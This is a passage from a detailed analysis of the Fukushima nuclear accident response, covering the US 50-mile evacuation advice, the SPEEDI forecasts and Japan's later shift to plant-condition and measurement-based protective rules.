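The second run was close at Kawafusa but more than ten times too high at Fukushima City, where the first run was more than fifty times too high. The longer-term projections were less accurate. The runs gave a first-year dose from the ground of 450 to 2,200 mSv at 40 miles, roughly the distance of Fukushima City. The UN's scientific committee on radiation later estimated that adults in the city had received about 4 mSv in the first year, allowing for time spent indoors.

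One reason is that the NRC assumed a release four to six times as large as Japan later estimated, and assumed it would escape in 10 to 15 hours instead of over many days. Japan's June 2011 report to the IAEA put the actual release at about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ Bq of iodine-131.

Jaczko told Webb that events had confirmed the recommendation, since Japan had raised its estimate of the release and was protecting people well beyond 12 miles. The readings justified a larger zone in one direction, but not an 80-kilometre circle. A steady 104 µSv per hour gives 10 mSv in four days, so by American standards the people around Kawafusa should have left, but Japan had not yet told them to. The peak in Fukushima City was less than a quarter of that rate. These figures leave out radioactive material that people inhaled.

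### Judging the decision without the outcome

Nobody in Washington could have known any of this on 16 March. A fair judgement of the 50-mile recommendation has to weigh how likely a large release seemed at the time and how much harm the advice itself might do.

Holdren was unusual in giving probabilities. Asked what the pool fires could mean for Tokyo, Holdren estimated a 1% chance of doses as high as 100 mSv there over the next few weeks and about a 10% chance of 10 to 20 mSv. Holdren would have given the same instruction for Washington if an accident in Philadelphia had created those odds there. The estimate was a personal judgement, and an interruption delayed the reply until after midnight, when the recommendation was already public. But an official who received it could see both how high the doses might be and how unlikely they were, while the RASCAL tables showed only how high they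 might be.

Leaving was probably easy for most of the Americans concerned. They were relatively few, although Ruland did not know how many lived in the zone, and many could go to Tokyo or fly home. Given a modest chance of a very large release, advising them to leave was defensible. The same advice would have been far more dangerous for the roughly two million people living within 80 kilometres, who included hospital patients and care-home residents. The NRC did not make this distinction and said that it would have recommended the same distance in the United States, where the advice would have applied to everyone.

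### Worst cases for Tokyo

The NRC's runs were scenarios, and Corradini's term "what-if" described them accurately. A scenario works out what would follow if certain events occurred, whether or not anyone expects them to. A forecast estimates what will happen from the most likely inputs, ideally with some indication of how wrong it could be. The runs were too pessimistic about damage to be forecasts. A bounding calculation uses inputs chosen so that the real outcome should be no worse. The runs did not set that upper limit because they left out Unit 1 and three of the fuel pools, and the second run used weather that dispersed the plume.

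NRC staff did run a simple bounding check later that month. NRC emails show that when staff sent Livermore a release estimate for Unit 1, they multiplied the original estimate by six to represent a 12-day release. They then confirmed that the result did not exceed the amount of radioactive material in the core.

A bounding calculation is most useful when it shows that people would be safe even in the worst case, because officials then do not need to know how likely that case is. Otherwise, they still have to estimate the odds before they can decide.

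British scientists reached a reassuring conclusion. On 15 March the government's chief scientific adviser, John Beddington, explained it by telephone to the British embassy in Tokyo and British residents. He described a reasonable worst case, a British planning term for the worst outcome that is still plausible after highly unlikely ones are excluded. In this scenario, cooling would fail, a reactor would melt down and explode, and radioactive material would rise about 500 metres. The wind would carry it to Tokyo, where rain would bring it down. Even so, Beddington said, the serious danger would be within about 30 kilometres of the plant, and people in Tokyo would have no health problem. At Chernobyl, by comparison, the fire had lifted material to about 9,000 metres and burned for much longer.

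The embassy published a transcript, so residents could read the assumptions and see what would change the conclusion. The explanation was much clearer than the NRC's, but it was very confident given that Unit 4 had just exploded, and it covered reactors, not a burning fuel pool. Britons in Tokyo had been told that the radiation would not harm them, but the Foreign Office soon advised them to consider leaving because of possible disruption to transport and supplies. It also adopted the American 80-kilometre distance as an extra precaution.

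American officials had more than one worst case for Tokyo. Holdren expected rough White House calculations to show more than 100 mSv there if the wind blew steadily towards the city throughout a release lasting 3 to 12 hours. He added that this was unlikely and that forecasters expected the wind to blow out to sea until Sunday. *PROMETHEUS TRAP (3)*, a newspaper account of the American response, reports that a supercomputer calculation using weather data showed that Tokyo would probably escape fallout even in a worst case. Kurt Campbell, the senior State Department official for East Asia, concluded that an immediate evacuation of the city was unnecessary. The two results are compatible because the White House calculations assumed the worst wind, while the supercomputer calculation apparently used the expected weather. An official who saw only that both were labelled "worst case" would have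 thought that the experts disagreed. Aoki writes that such analyses informed a discussion about moving as many as 80,000 Americans out of the Tokyo and Yokohama area.

Japan's prime minister, Naoto Kan, commissioned his own scenario on 22 March, asking Kondo what could happen if the accident got worse. Kondo delivered a short report three days later. The scenario began with a hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 that forced workers to abandon the site. Without them, cooling would fail at the other reactors and pools, and the fuel in Unit 4's pool would melt. Kondo's team applied the contamination limits that Soviet authorities had used after Chernobyl and found that compulsory relocation could extend 170 kilometres or more from the plant. Voluntary relocation might be allowed as far as 250 kilometres away, an area that included Tokyo.

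Kondo's report gave no probability for this chain of events. It was useful to Kan because it showed which failures the government most needed to prevent, above all losing the workers and the Unit 4 pool. Only a small group saw it, and the government did not treat it as an official document until the end of 2011. After its contents became public in January 2012, Goshi Hosono, by then the minister in charge of the accident response, said that the scenario was hypothetical, that people would have had time to leave and that publishing the report could have caused excessive alarm.

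The first two reasons could have been printed on the report's cover. Because the government withheld the report, the public first encountered it as something officials had hidden, and many readers took it as a forecast of what had nearly happened. A later study, von Hippel and Schoeppner's *Reducing the Danger from Fires in Spent Fuel Pools*, reinforced that impression by calculating that 35 million people might have had to relocate if the Unit 4 pool had burned and the wind had blown towards Tokyo. Retellings often leave out one or both of those conditions.

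Many accounts call Kondo's report the "devil's scenario", a phrase that came from Yukio Edano. Kondo's scenario concerned Fukushima Daiichi alone, but Edano, as quoted in Law in Action's *Devil's Idea for Tokyo's End*, was describing a private fear that releases from both Fukushima Daiichi and Fukushima Daini would mean the end of Tokyo.

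## Whether the Japanese forecasts could have been used: the inquiries of 2011 to 2013

The American runs calculated doses from a release that the NRC had assumed, whereas SPEEDI's hourly maps showed only the direction a release would travel. Japanese investigators disagreed about whether those maps would have been useful. By Chino's count, three reports concluded that officials should have used SPEEDI for the evacuation: one from the government's inquiry, one from a private commission and the government's own report to the IAEA. The Diet inquiry, an independent commission set up by parliament, concluded that the forecasts had limited value for evacuation decisions.

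### What the inquiries concluded

In *Observations and Proposals Regarding Problems Identified through Investigations and Inquiries to Date* (December 2011), the government's inquiry first argued that the forecasts could have been used. Its members objected that the evacuation orders had told people only to leave a marked area. Residents did not know how far to go or in which direction, and they followed mayors who were guessing. The inquiry argued that with the unit-release forecasts, the towns "would probably have been able to decide" on suitable routes, because local people knew the state of the roads.

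The inquiry conceded that ministers would presumably have drawn the same zones even if they had heard about SPEEDI. But it thought that hearing about it might have changed later discussions, by making ministers consider who would be downwind when TEPCO vented a reactor.

The inquiry (ICANPS) added advice about timing in its final report of July 2012. On 15 March, people between 20 and 30 kilometres from the plant were ordered to stay indoors. According to the report, they should have done so while officials watched the forecasts, then left from about seven the next morning, when the plume was predicted to be over the sea. The inquiry chose this case because readings at the plant gate showed that a large release was under way.

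The National Diet of Japan's inquiry reported the same month. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* concluded that without source-term data, SPEEDI's output was not accurate or reliable enough for drawing evacuation zones. It called for the government to strengthen radiation monitoring instead.

They also tried to correct a misunderstanding about the map that the Nuclear Safety Commission published on 23 March 2011. Many people believed that the government had this map while they were fleeing and suppressed it. But the commission made the map by working backwards from measurements, so it could not have existed on 15 March. The Diet inquiry was right about that map, but the safety agency did have a genuine forecast of contamination to the north-west by 06:51 on 15 March, and the public did not see it until the government released its SPEEDI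 results weeks later.

### Which decisions need the amount

The two inquiries agreed about zones, but the government's inquiry still argued for using the maps. A little algebra shows why these positions are consistent.

Let r be a plan, such as taking the coast road at three o'clock or staying indoors until morning. Let Q(s) be the amount the plant releases in hour s, and let k(r, s) be the dose that a person following the plan would receive from each unit released in that hour. Anyone with a full set of unit-release maps can estimate k. The person's total dose is the sum over all the hours of the release:

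D(r) = Σ Q(s) · k(r, s)

To draw a zone, officials need Q in becquerels so they can find the places where D exceeds a criterion, such as 50 mSv to the thyroid. To choose between two roads, they need to know only which gives the lower dose. If the whole release happens in one hour, Q multiplies both doses equally, so the better road is the one with the lower k for that hour, though officials must still know which hour it is. For a longer release, they must also know roughly how it is spread over time, unless one road is better in every hour when a release might happen.

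This exception roughly applied on the afternoon of 15 March. Every hourly forecast from 13:00 until 02:00 the next morning showed the plume heading west to north-west. People leaving Minamisoma were therefore better off taking the road north towards Sendai, if it was open, than the road through Iitate, whichever of those hours brought the worst release. The exception did not apply at dawn on 12 March, because the forecast direction changed repeatedly during the day, so advice about direction would have depended on guessing when the release would come.

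The Diet inquiry objected to using SPEEDI to set evacuation zones, but towns might still have been able to use it to choose roads and departure times. Whether they could have depends on how accurately it predicted the plume's direction and on what anyone knew about the timing of the releases.

### Checking the forecasts against the monitoring posts

Neither inquiry could use the best evidence about the forecasts' accuracy, because Fukushima Prefecture did not publish the readings from its monitoring stations until 21 September 2012, two months after the final reports. According to Yamazawa, Kimura and colleagues (2016), in *Sheltering or Evacuation*, the tsunami washed away four of the 23 stations around the nuclear plants. Most of the others kept measuring, 15 of them until their emergency generators ran out of fuel around 15 March. But their data line failed on the afternoon of the earthquake,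 so staff could read only the station on their own site.

This weakens the Diet inquiry's case for preferring monitoring, at least in March 2011. SPEEDI was still producing maps, but the monitoring network had failed in much the same way as ERSS. The instruments were working, but nobody could retrieve their data.

Chino compared the hourly maps with the recovered readings. The table gives the main results.

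| Time | Monitoring post | Dose rate (µSv per hour) | Arrival of the forecast plume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:00, 12 March | Kamihatori, 5.6 km north-west | 1,590 | One to two hours late |
| 17:00, 12 March | Shinzan, 3.9 km north-north-west | 904 | About right |
| 13:00, 15 March | Yamada, 4.1 km west-north-west | 232 | About two hours late |
| 21:00, 15 March | Namie, 8.6 km north-north-west | 32 | About right |
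| 00:00, 16 March | Yamada, 4.1 km west-north-west | 1,020 | Two to three hours late |

Chino concludes that officials could have used the forecasts if they had allowed for errors of a few hours. But wherever the forecasts in the table were wrong, the plume arrived earlier than predicted, so a family that planned to be off the road before the predicted arrival could have been caught in the plume. At the rate the plume was turning on the morning of 15 March, a two-hour error in timing equals an error of about 25 degrees in direction, or about 9 kilometres at a distance of 20 kilometres from the plant.

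The forecasts failed more seriously in the near-still air of the mornings of 12 and 13 March. On the 12th, dose rates were raised in Namie, which lay in almost the opposite direction from the forecast plume. The leak was still small, and the highest concentration of iodine-131 in the prefecture's dust samples that morning was 166 Bq per cubic metre. An adult breathing that air for an hour would have received about 0.03 mSv to the thyroid. The same error would have been dangerous if a large release had occurred in the same weather.

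Forecast maps of total contamination over a whole day were more accurate than the hourly ones. According to Chino, errors in timing largely cancel out because a plume that arrives two hours late still leaves its material in roughly the right place. One such forecast, delivered at 06:51 on 15 March, correctly pointed to the north-west, where contamination on land was worst.

Even a unit-release map that showed the right direction could not have shown whether people should shelter or leave. At Kamihatori, the dose rate fell from 1,590 to 30 µSv per hour by 15 March, while at Shinzan it fell only from 904 to about 200. Chino attributes the difference to what passed over each place. The gas that reached Kamihatori had been vented through water, which removed much of the iodine and caesium, while the explosion that affected Shinzan released more of the material that settles on the ground. A few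 hours indoors might have protected people at Kamihatori, but those at Shinzan needed to leave.

Chino's agency has a stake in SPEEDI, but others can repeat the comparison because the forecasts and readings are public. The comparison covers only selected periods and gives no overall score for hits and false alarms. The monitoring posts it names are within about 15 kilometres of the plant, while the disputed journeys took people 20 to 50 kilometres away. There was little to check for 13 and 14 March, when the plume was mostly over the sea.

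The Meteorological Society of Japan endorsed the forecasts, but this adds little independent evidence. Its president, Toshiki Iwasaki, argues in his part of the report by Yamazawa and colleagues that such models' ability to reproduce the plume's approximate movement "has been proven". He cites Chino's article and a Science Council of Japan comparison of models run after the accident.

Yousuke Sato and colleagues carried out a more demanding test of dispersion models in general in *Model Intercomparison of Atmospheric 137Cs From the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plant Accident* (2018). They ran a hindcast, which is a calculation of a past event using data gathered since, and gave twelve models the same weather data and the same estimate of the release. Taken together, the models captured only 40% of the episodes in which instruments had detected radioactive caesium in the air, and errors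 in the weather data mattered most. However, the models reproduced the overall pattern of contamination on the ground well.

The study's instruments were spread across eastern Japan, which made the task harder than predicting a direction a few kilometres from the plant. The result still supports Chino's distinction between the two kinds of map. Officials had better reason to trust the day-long forecast of contamination than the predicted hour of arrival in a particular town.

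### What anyone could know about the release times

Venting should have been the easiest release to time. At Unit 1, the operators were told to prepare at about midnight on 11 March, but they had to work without power in a damaged and increasingly radioactive building, and venting did not begin until about 14:00 the next day. By then, the wind was blowing inland instead of out to sea. A town that had planned for venting at night would have prepared for the wrong wind direction, although a new forecast just before the valves opened could have corrected the mistake.

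Nobody outside the plant knew when to expect the hydrogen explosion that came an hour later. SPEEDI's good prediction of the resulting plume is therefore evidence of the model's accuracy, but little evidence of how much warning it could have given.

On 15 March the difficulty was knowing how long the release would last. Genki Katata and colleagues, several of them from Chino's agency, later reconstructed separate large releases that morning and that night. They concluded in 2015 that the changing release, the wind and rain had combined to cause the worst contamination. An official who saw the gate readings drop at lunchtime could reasonably have thought the danger was passing.

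Iwasaki proposes to solve the problem of timing by having forecasters assume that a release is always happening, treat the map as a guide to relative risk, and widen the warning area to allow for errors in place and time. He accepts that this method will produce false alarms but says it "will never fail to issue an alarm". The morning of 12 March is a counterexample, since the maps showed the plume heading out to sea while dose rates rose inland. In still air, a warning area wide enough to be safe would be nearly a circle, which officials can draw without a model.

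The alternative proposed by the government's inquiry also looks less safe. Chino judged the forecasts probably accurate enough to time an evacuation on 16 March. But according to a footnote in the inquiry's *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, the forecast plume returned to land, towards the south and south-west, from 12:00 to 14:00 that day. Readings at monitoring posts to the south and west had already begun to rise between 11:00 and 12:00, and at 12:30 the dose rate near the gate reached 10,850 µSv per hour.

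People leaving at seven would therefore have had four or five hours before the plume came back over land. The hourly maps covered too few hours to show the whole period to anyone setting out. The plume's return to the south mattered little to families heading north or north-west, but a great deal to anyone on the road to Iwaki.

The advice to wait would also have been wrong for the Namie evacuees in Tsushima, which the plume was about to reach. At the dose rate the science ministry's team measured in nearby Kawafusa that evening, a person outdoors would have received about 3.4 mSv by seven the next morning. In its later guidance for schools, the ministry assumed that a wooden house cuts the dose from radiation outside to 40% of the outdoor level. On that assumption, a person indoors would have received about 1.4 mSv, not counting the dose from contaminated air that leaked in.

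The forecasts delivered before 07:00 on 15 March supported leaving Tsushima that morning, which Namie's mayor decided to do without having seen them. The same forecasts supported staying indoors or taking the northern road for people in Minamisoma who had not left by mid-afternoon. Useful advice would have had to differ between towns and change during the day.

### How much radiation better advice could have avoided

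Advice about routes and times could not have spared people more radiation than they actually received. Later dose estimates therefore give an upper limit on how much exposure using the forecasts could have prevented.

In April 2011, Shinji Tokonami and colleagues measured iodine-131 in the thyroids of 62 people, including residents of Tsushima and evacuees from Minamisoma. They calculated doses in *Thyroid doses for evacuees from the Fukushima nuclear accident* (2012) by assuming that people had inhaled the iodine on 15 March. The median dose was 4.2 mSv for children and 3.5 mSv for adults, and the highest doses were 23 and 33 mSv, respectively. All were below the 50 mSv criterion for giving stable iodine. The group was small and included few children, so it could have missed people with higher doses.

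In a much larger survey, Tetsuo Ishikawa and colleagues (2015) estimated doses from radiation outside the body for 421,394 residents of Fukushima Prefecture over the first four months, using residents' own records of where they had been. The average was 0.8 mSv, and 99.4% of people received less than 3 mSv. The highest estimate was 25 mSv.

In its 2020 report, the UN's scientific committee on radiation used models to estimate that infants from the evacuated communities received average thyroid doses of about 2 to 30 mSv in the first year. These figures include exposure by all routes, and forecasts could not have prevented all of it.

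As a rough estimate, perfect advice on 15 March could have spared a typical evacuee from Namie or Minamisoma a few millisieverts to the thyroid and perhaps 1 millisievert or less from radiation outside the body. The most exposed might have avoided a few tens of millisieverts to the thyroid. Real advice would have achieved less because some people left before the plume turned, some would not have received the message, and wooden houses keep out only part of the contaminated air.

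Iodine tablets could have reduced the thyroid dose further, and one town distributed them without SPEEDI forecasts. Late on 14 March, officials in Miharu, an inland town west of the plant, expected their residents to be exposed and decided to hand out tablets. They announced the distribution at about 13:00 the next day, around the time the plume was turning inland, and reached about 95% of those eligible. The prefecture told the town to stop and take the tablets back because the national government had given no instruction, but Miharu refused. ICANPS concluded that the lack of an instruction did not make the town's decision improper.

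The circular evacuation zones, which ministers drew without a forecast, probably prevented far more exposure than better evacuation routes could have. The UN committee's 2013 report estimated that evacuation spared adults in some communities up to about 50 mSv to the whole body, and infants up to about 750 mSv to the thyroid.

Outside the circles, the delay of more than five weeks in acting on measurements probably added more to people's radiation doses than the choice of road did. A few hours' travel at the Kawafusa dose rate would have added only about a millisievert, so external doses of 10 or 20 mSv must generally have built up over days or weeks in contaminated places. Officials could have used a forecast to send monitoring teams there sooner, but ministers would still have had to act on what the teams found.

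These doses were low partly by luck, because most of the release went out over the Pacific. If the plant had released ten times as much on the evening of 15 March, the same journeys would have given a typical evacuee about 40 mSv to the thyroid, and good advice would have prevented ten times as much exposure. Officials deciding what to do that morning could not assume that doses would be as low as they turned out to be.

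### The deaths caused by evacuation

The National Diet of Japan inquiry found that 60 patients from hospitals and nursing homes died in March 2011 from complications related to the evacuation. Many of them had been moved long distances without proper medical care.

The worst failures occurred at Futaba Hospital in Okuma, about five kilometres from the plant, where many patients were bedridden. ICANPS reconstructed the attempts to rescue them. On 12 March, soldiers sent to collect people left behind could not find the off-site centre or reach their commanders by radio, and turned back. The prefecture's disaster headquarters knew that many of the patients could not get up, but its teams did not share the information, and on 14 March it sent vehicles unsuitable for bedridden patients.

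The patients evacuated that day spent about five hours travelling from a radiation screening site in Minamisoma to a school gymnasium in Iwaki. While they were travelling, several hospitals agreed to take them, but nobody could tell the soldiers, who had no radio. On 15 March, a rescue team left without noticing 35 patients in a separate building.

A forecast could have helped these patients only if officials had used it to justify letting them wait. In hindsight, there was a case for waiting, even after the wind turned inland again. The highest dose rate Chino reports from the Ono monitoring post, also in Okuma and about five kilometres from the plant, is 390 µSv per hour on 15 March. A full day outdoors at that rate would give a dose of 9.4 mSv. ICANPS puts the level inside a concrete building at about a tenth of the level outdoors, which would reduce the dose to about 0.9 mSv, though patients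 would also have breathed some contaminated air.

But nobody on 12 March could promise that the dose rate would stay that low. At five kilometres, the IAEA's worst case includes fatal doses within hours. Doctors and nurses would also have had to stay with the patients in a building short of supplies. A map without a dose could not show whether staying was safe. Officials could have made the move itself less dangerous by finding ambulances and hospital beds before anyone left.

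Michio Murakami and colleagues tried to put the risks of evacuation and radiation on one scale, in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?* (2015). They studied three nursing homes in Minamisoma with 191 residents and 184 staff, and calculated the total loss of life expectancy under four scenarios:

| Scenario | Life expectancy lost by residents and staff |
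|---|---|
| The rapid evacuation that took place | 11,000 person-days |
| Staying, with a dose of 100 mSv each | 5,800 person-days |
| Staying, with a dose of 20 mSv each | 1,100 person-days |
| A carefully prepared evacuation | 27 person-days |

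## Japan's move from forecasts to measurements, 2012 to 2026

In September 2012, Japan replaced the bodies that had overseen nuclear safety with a single regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). Under the NRA's emergency guidelines, which came into force on 31 October, the condition of the plant triggers the first protective actions and radiation readings trigger the later ones, so officials can order all of them without a dose forecast.

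### Plant conditions first, readings afterwards

The *Convention on Nuclear Safety National Report of Japan* (2025), by the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), describes the present arrangements. Plant operators use emergency action levels to place an accident in one of three classes. At an alert, agencies prepare monitoring teams and transport. At a site area emergency, people within about 5 kilometres who need extra time or care, such as the elderly and pregnant women, leave or take shelter. At a general emergency, when a harmful release is very likely, everyone else within 5 kilometres leaves and takes stable iodine, and people between 5 and 30 kilometres go indoors. The NRA drafts the instructions, and the prime minister declares the emergency and heads the response.

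After a release, officials act on operational intervention levels. Where the dose rate one metre above the ground exceeds 500 µSv per hour, they must mark out the area and evacuate it within a few hours. Above 20 µSv per hour, they must mark out the area within a day and relocate the people in it within about a week. Above 0.5 µSv per hour, they test food and drinking water.

The NRA secretariat's *原子力災害時の屋内退避の運用に関するＱ＆Ａ* (2025), a Q&A on sheltering, explains why officials don't plan to evacuate everyone within 30 kilometres of a plant. They aim to keep doses below 100 mSv in the first week rather than at zero, because the hurried evacuations of 2011 killed people and a plume could catch evacuees in a traffic jam. They consider a dose above that level very unlikely beyond 5 kilometres. An ordinary house cuts exposure by about half.

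### The 2011 accident under the present rules

The table shows readings from 2011 alongside what the present rules would require if the Fukushima accident happened again with the same releases and weather.

| Time | Fukushima, 2011 | Present rules |
|---|---|---|
| 16:45, 11 March | TEPCO reports that it cannot confirm emergency cooling at two reactors | Everyone within 5 km leaves, and people from 5 to 30 km go indoors |
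| 15:00, 12 March | 1,590 µSv per hour at Kamihatori, 5.6 km away | Evacuate the area within a few hours |
| 21:00, 12 March | 20 µSv per hour in Minamisoma, about 25 km away | Stay indoors, and relocate within a week if the rate goes higher |
| During 15 March | Dose rates rise at prefectural offices beyond 30 km | No automatic order to go indoors |
| 20:40, 15 March | Up to 330 µSv per hour at Kawafusa, about 20 km away | Mark out the area within a day and relocate people within a week |

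If ministers had acted on TEPCO's report at once, evacuation would have started about four hours earlier. Most of Namie's residents would have stayed indoors at home instead of moving to Tsushima and then, three days later, to Nihonmatsu.

Kamihatori would have been 600 metres outside the evacuation zone when the plume from Unit 1 arrived. A person would have received 1.6 mSv in an hour outdoors at the 15:00 rate, or about 0.8 mSv inside an ordinary house. Officials would then have had to evacuate everyone within hours. Half an hour after the reading, the Unit 1 building exploded, and the wind carried a new plume north-west and north. The evacuation order could have put people on the road just as that plume arrived.

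Officials could not have waited for a reading and still got these people indoors in time. In a wind of 3 metres per second, a plume takes 28 minutes to travel from a monitoring post 5 kilometres from the plant to a town at 10 kilometres, and less than three hours to travel from the plant to 30 kilometres. Officials avoid this problem by ordering people to shelter when the plant is in trouble, usually well before a release.

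People between 5 and 30 kilometres from the plant do not take iodine tablets when they go indoors, so they could follow every instruction and still receive a thyroid dose above the international criterion for taking them. In the plume example, a release of 10¹⁵ Bq of iodine vapour gave an adult outdoors, 10 kilometres downwind, a thyroid dose of 190 mSv. The NRA's *原子力災害発生時の防護措置の考え方* (2016), a two-page paper on protective actions, estimates that a wooden house cuts the dose from inhalation to about a quarter. That would leave 48 mSv, just under the criterion. If the house only halved the dose, 95 mSv would remain.

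Beyond 30 kilometres, there may be no warning before the plume arrives. Officials can extend the order to shelter, but they have to recognise the need from the state of the plant or from radiation readings. In the report by Yamazawa and colleagues, Toshiki Iwasaki objects that a monitoring post records only current conditions at its own site and may miss radioactive material passing overhead. Yamazawa adds that a dose rate alone is a poor basis for deciding how to protect people from a plume.

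The dose rate at Kawafusa falls between the present rule's two main thresholds, so residents would have had up to a week to leave. Even if the rate had stayed at 330 µSv per hour, a week inside an ordinary house would have given them about 28 mSv. In 2011, the government took more than five weeks just to designate the area for evacuation, so the present rule would have been much faster there.

Relying on measurements requires working instruments. After the Noto earthquake of January 2024, as many as 18 of the roughly 116 monitoring posts around the Shika nuclear plant stopped sending data. The reactors were already shut down, and no dangerous release followed.

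### What the NRA decided in 2014 and 2016

The NRA's first guidelines still gave dispersion models two uses. FoE Japan's *原子力災害対策指針改定に関する質問および関連情報* (2015), a briefing by an environmental campaign group, reproduces the wording. Officials were to use a model such as SPEEDI to estimate a release by working backwards from readings. Before any deliberate release of radioactive material by the operators, officials were also to use weather and dispersion forecasts as reference information for evacuation.

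On 8 October 2014, the NRA decided that when officials choose protective measures, "calculation results through SPEEDI shall not be used", as Yamazawa and colleagues translate it. It then proposed deleting both passages from the guidelines and asked for public comments until 3 April 2015. The Meteorological Society of Japan told the NRA to keep using models. FoE Japan argued that officials had mishandled SPEEDI in 2011 and should fix the way they used it, but the NRA removed the passages.

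FoE Japan's *脱原発・エネルギーシフトに向けて* (2015), an appeal for comments, quotes the reasoning of Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The NRA considered it dangerous to plan an evacuation assuming that a model could accurately predict the timing, size and reach of a release. It also argued that officials could act immediately based on the reactor's condition.

The NRA set out the argument more fully in the paper it approved on 16 March 2016. It said that nobody can predict when a plume will leave the plant, so dispersion results are unreliable whether modellers estimate the source term or assume a unit release. It also said that telling people which way a plume will go would confuse the evacuation and could increase their exposure, and that evacuees cannot change their destination or route on the way. It concluded that people who leave before a release should do so according to their distance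 from the plant, following a plan made in advance.

The argument is strongest on timing, as the delayed venting of Unit 1 showed in 2011. But uncertain timing does not necessarily make a unit-release map unreliable. Chino found that SPEEDI's predicted directions were usually right to within a few hours, and officials who do not know the hour of a release can still use such maps if the predicted direction is the same for every likely hour.

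The argument also applies poorly to deliberate venting. The NRA's secretariat expects to warn people at least several hours before a typical filtered vent, in which the gas passes through a filter before release. One of the deleted passages covered this situation. Under the secretariat's proposed wording, officials would announce the time after which a release may begin and ask people not to go out, without singling out the towns downwind.

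The NRA's choice is defensible for people who are already sheltering. If the warning covers towns that the plume misses, residents there lose a few hours when they could have fetched food, but nobody is hurt if the wind changes. The NRA's case is weaker for people who have to travel, because they must choose a road and when to leave with or without a forecast.

### The compromise with the governors

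Governors near nuclear plants wanted to keep the forecasts. In July 2015, the National Governors' Association sent the government two sets of proposals on nuclear safety and emergency planning. Ministers responded on 11 March 2016, the fifth anniversary of the earthquake, at a meeting with governors Keiji Yamada of Kyoto, who chaired the association, and Hirohiko Izumida of Niigata. The meeting lasted 25 minutes, according to the ministerial council's minutes (2016). Yoshihide Suga, the chief cabinet secretary, said it was the first time the government and the governors had tackled nuclear emergencies together in this way.

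Kyoto City's *「原子力災害対策充実に向けた考え方」の概要* summarises what they agreed on dispersion calculations:

- Local governments may use them when preparing their plans.
- The national government will give technical and financial support on request, and plant operators will supply calculations if asked.
- The national government will not stop local governments from using them as reference information, on their own judgement and responsibility.

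Five days later, the NRA approved its paper calling the same calculations unreliable. A governor who consulted a forecast during an accident would therefore have the government's permission but would be acting against the regulator's published advice, and would be responsible if the forecast proved wrong. Residents could also ask, as they did in Fukushima, why a governor had ignored a forecast that proved right.

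The ministries addressed the problem again in *原子力災害時における情報提供の在り方について* (2017), a report on informing the public in an emergency. It included cautions for local governments that chose to use the calculations, and kept the condition that they did so on their own responsibility. Two prefectures facing the same plume could therefore give their residents different advice, one based on a forecast and the other on the national guidelines.

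Local governments also need someone to produce the forecast. In slides for a 2024 symposium of the Atomic Energy Society of Japan, Yamazawa counted five to ten Japanese models that could cover the area within 30 kilometres of a plant, but only one was ready to run quickly. Many members of the Meteorological Society thought the society should help because the national government would neither use nor publish forecasts, and the society was considering how to do so.

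### The Science Council's challenge

On 26 September 2023, a subcommittee of the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, called for the NRA to change its policy. Its first proposal was that officials should base protective measures on both monitoring and forecasts. The subcommittee argued that readings are more reliable where they exist, but cannot show where a plume will be in three hours. Officials could also estimate the release more precisely by combining readings with forecasts.

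Second, the subcommittee proposed that the NRA revise its guidelines so that one set of rules covers the use of forecasts and states who is responsible for acting on them. It also wanted a standing arrangement for meteorologists and modellers to advise the NRA and the government during an accident. Finally, it proposed that national and local governments, scientists and residents plan the protective measures together and practise them in drills.

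Japan's nuclear emergency law requires the NRA to write the guidelines that local governments follow. The subcommittee's sharpest criticism was that the NRA had failed in its duty to local governments and the public by leaving those governments to use forecasts at their own risk. The subcommittee called this an "abnormal situation".

Some of the opinion's other claims are open to question. It says Japan's protective measures rely only on monitoring data, but plant conditions trigger the first orders. It dates the decision to stop using SPEEDI to 2016, although the NRA made it in 2014. The contributors included Iwasaki and Yamazawa, who had argued for forecasts for years. The NRA could fairly ask for a wider range of experts, including people who have run evacuations.

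None of this addresses the complaint about responsibility. The NRA could consistently either hold that forecasts are too dangerous to use or set conditions for using them. The 2016 compromise does neither, and it leaves the hardest technical judgement to the officials with the fewest specialists. The NRA appears not to have published a direct reply to the opinion, and its later documents describe the same system.

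### The sheltering rules of 2025

The NRA's next revision was about how long people could stay indoors. According to the Cabinet Office's *2025 Disaster Management White Paper*, the NRA discussed the matter with local governments around the Onagawa plant in January 2024 and set up a study team that March. The team met nine times. The Noto earthquake at the start of that January had destroyed houses and blocked roads, so people near a damaged plant there might have been unable to shelter at home or leave.

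The NRA announced the revised guidelines in September 2025. According to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, the government will decide on about the third day whether people should stay indoors. It may let them go out if there has been no release, and may lift the order once no radioactive air remains nearby. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said the three-day period reflected psychological stress, international standards and emergency stockpiles, which generally last about three days.

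According to the secretariat's answers, sheltering normally continues after the third day, with deliveries of food and other supplies. If an area cannot get enough, officials decide day by day whether its residents should leave. People may go out briefly for essential tasks such as collecting supplies, getting dialysis, clearing snow or feeding animals. The secretariat admits that they could be outdoors when a plume arrives, and that a warning might come only just before a release or even after it has begun. People whose homes have collapsed go to a nearby public shelter or, if they cannot reach one, leave the 30-kilometre zone.

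Officials can lift the order only when the reactor is stable, its cooling has backups and no further significant release is possible. Monitoring posts must also show steady dose rates, and air samplers must detect no radioactive material.

In 2011, the third day of sheltering would have ended on the evening of 14 March. With three reactors in trouble, officials could not have lifted the order. But a town that had run out of food or fuel might have started moving people the next morning, just before the release that caused the worst contamination on land. Its officials would have needed to know which road to take and whether to leave before noon. The guidelines provide no forecast to help with that decision.

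The NRA expects most accidents to be much smaller. Its study team simulated three accidents in which safety equipment installed since 2011 prevented the containment from failing. The highest one-week dose between 5 and 30 kilometres from the plant was slightly more than 10 mSv in the accident with a filtered vent, and below 1 mSv in the two with only leaks. The secretariat considers it quite likely that the equipment would work, but gives no probability and says that emergency plans must also cover the possibility that it fails. By March 2025, the government had confirmed detailed plans for nine of the 16 regions that needed them.

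### What forecasts decide in other countries

Japan's basic sequence matches the IAEA's, and its zones have the largest radii the IAEA suggests. The Science Council was therefore wrong if it meant that other countries wait for a forecast before acting. Those countries differ from Japan in how they let officials use a forecast after acting. Even the IAEA accepts a limited role for the projected wind direction.

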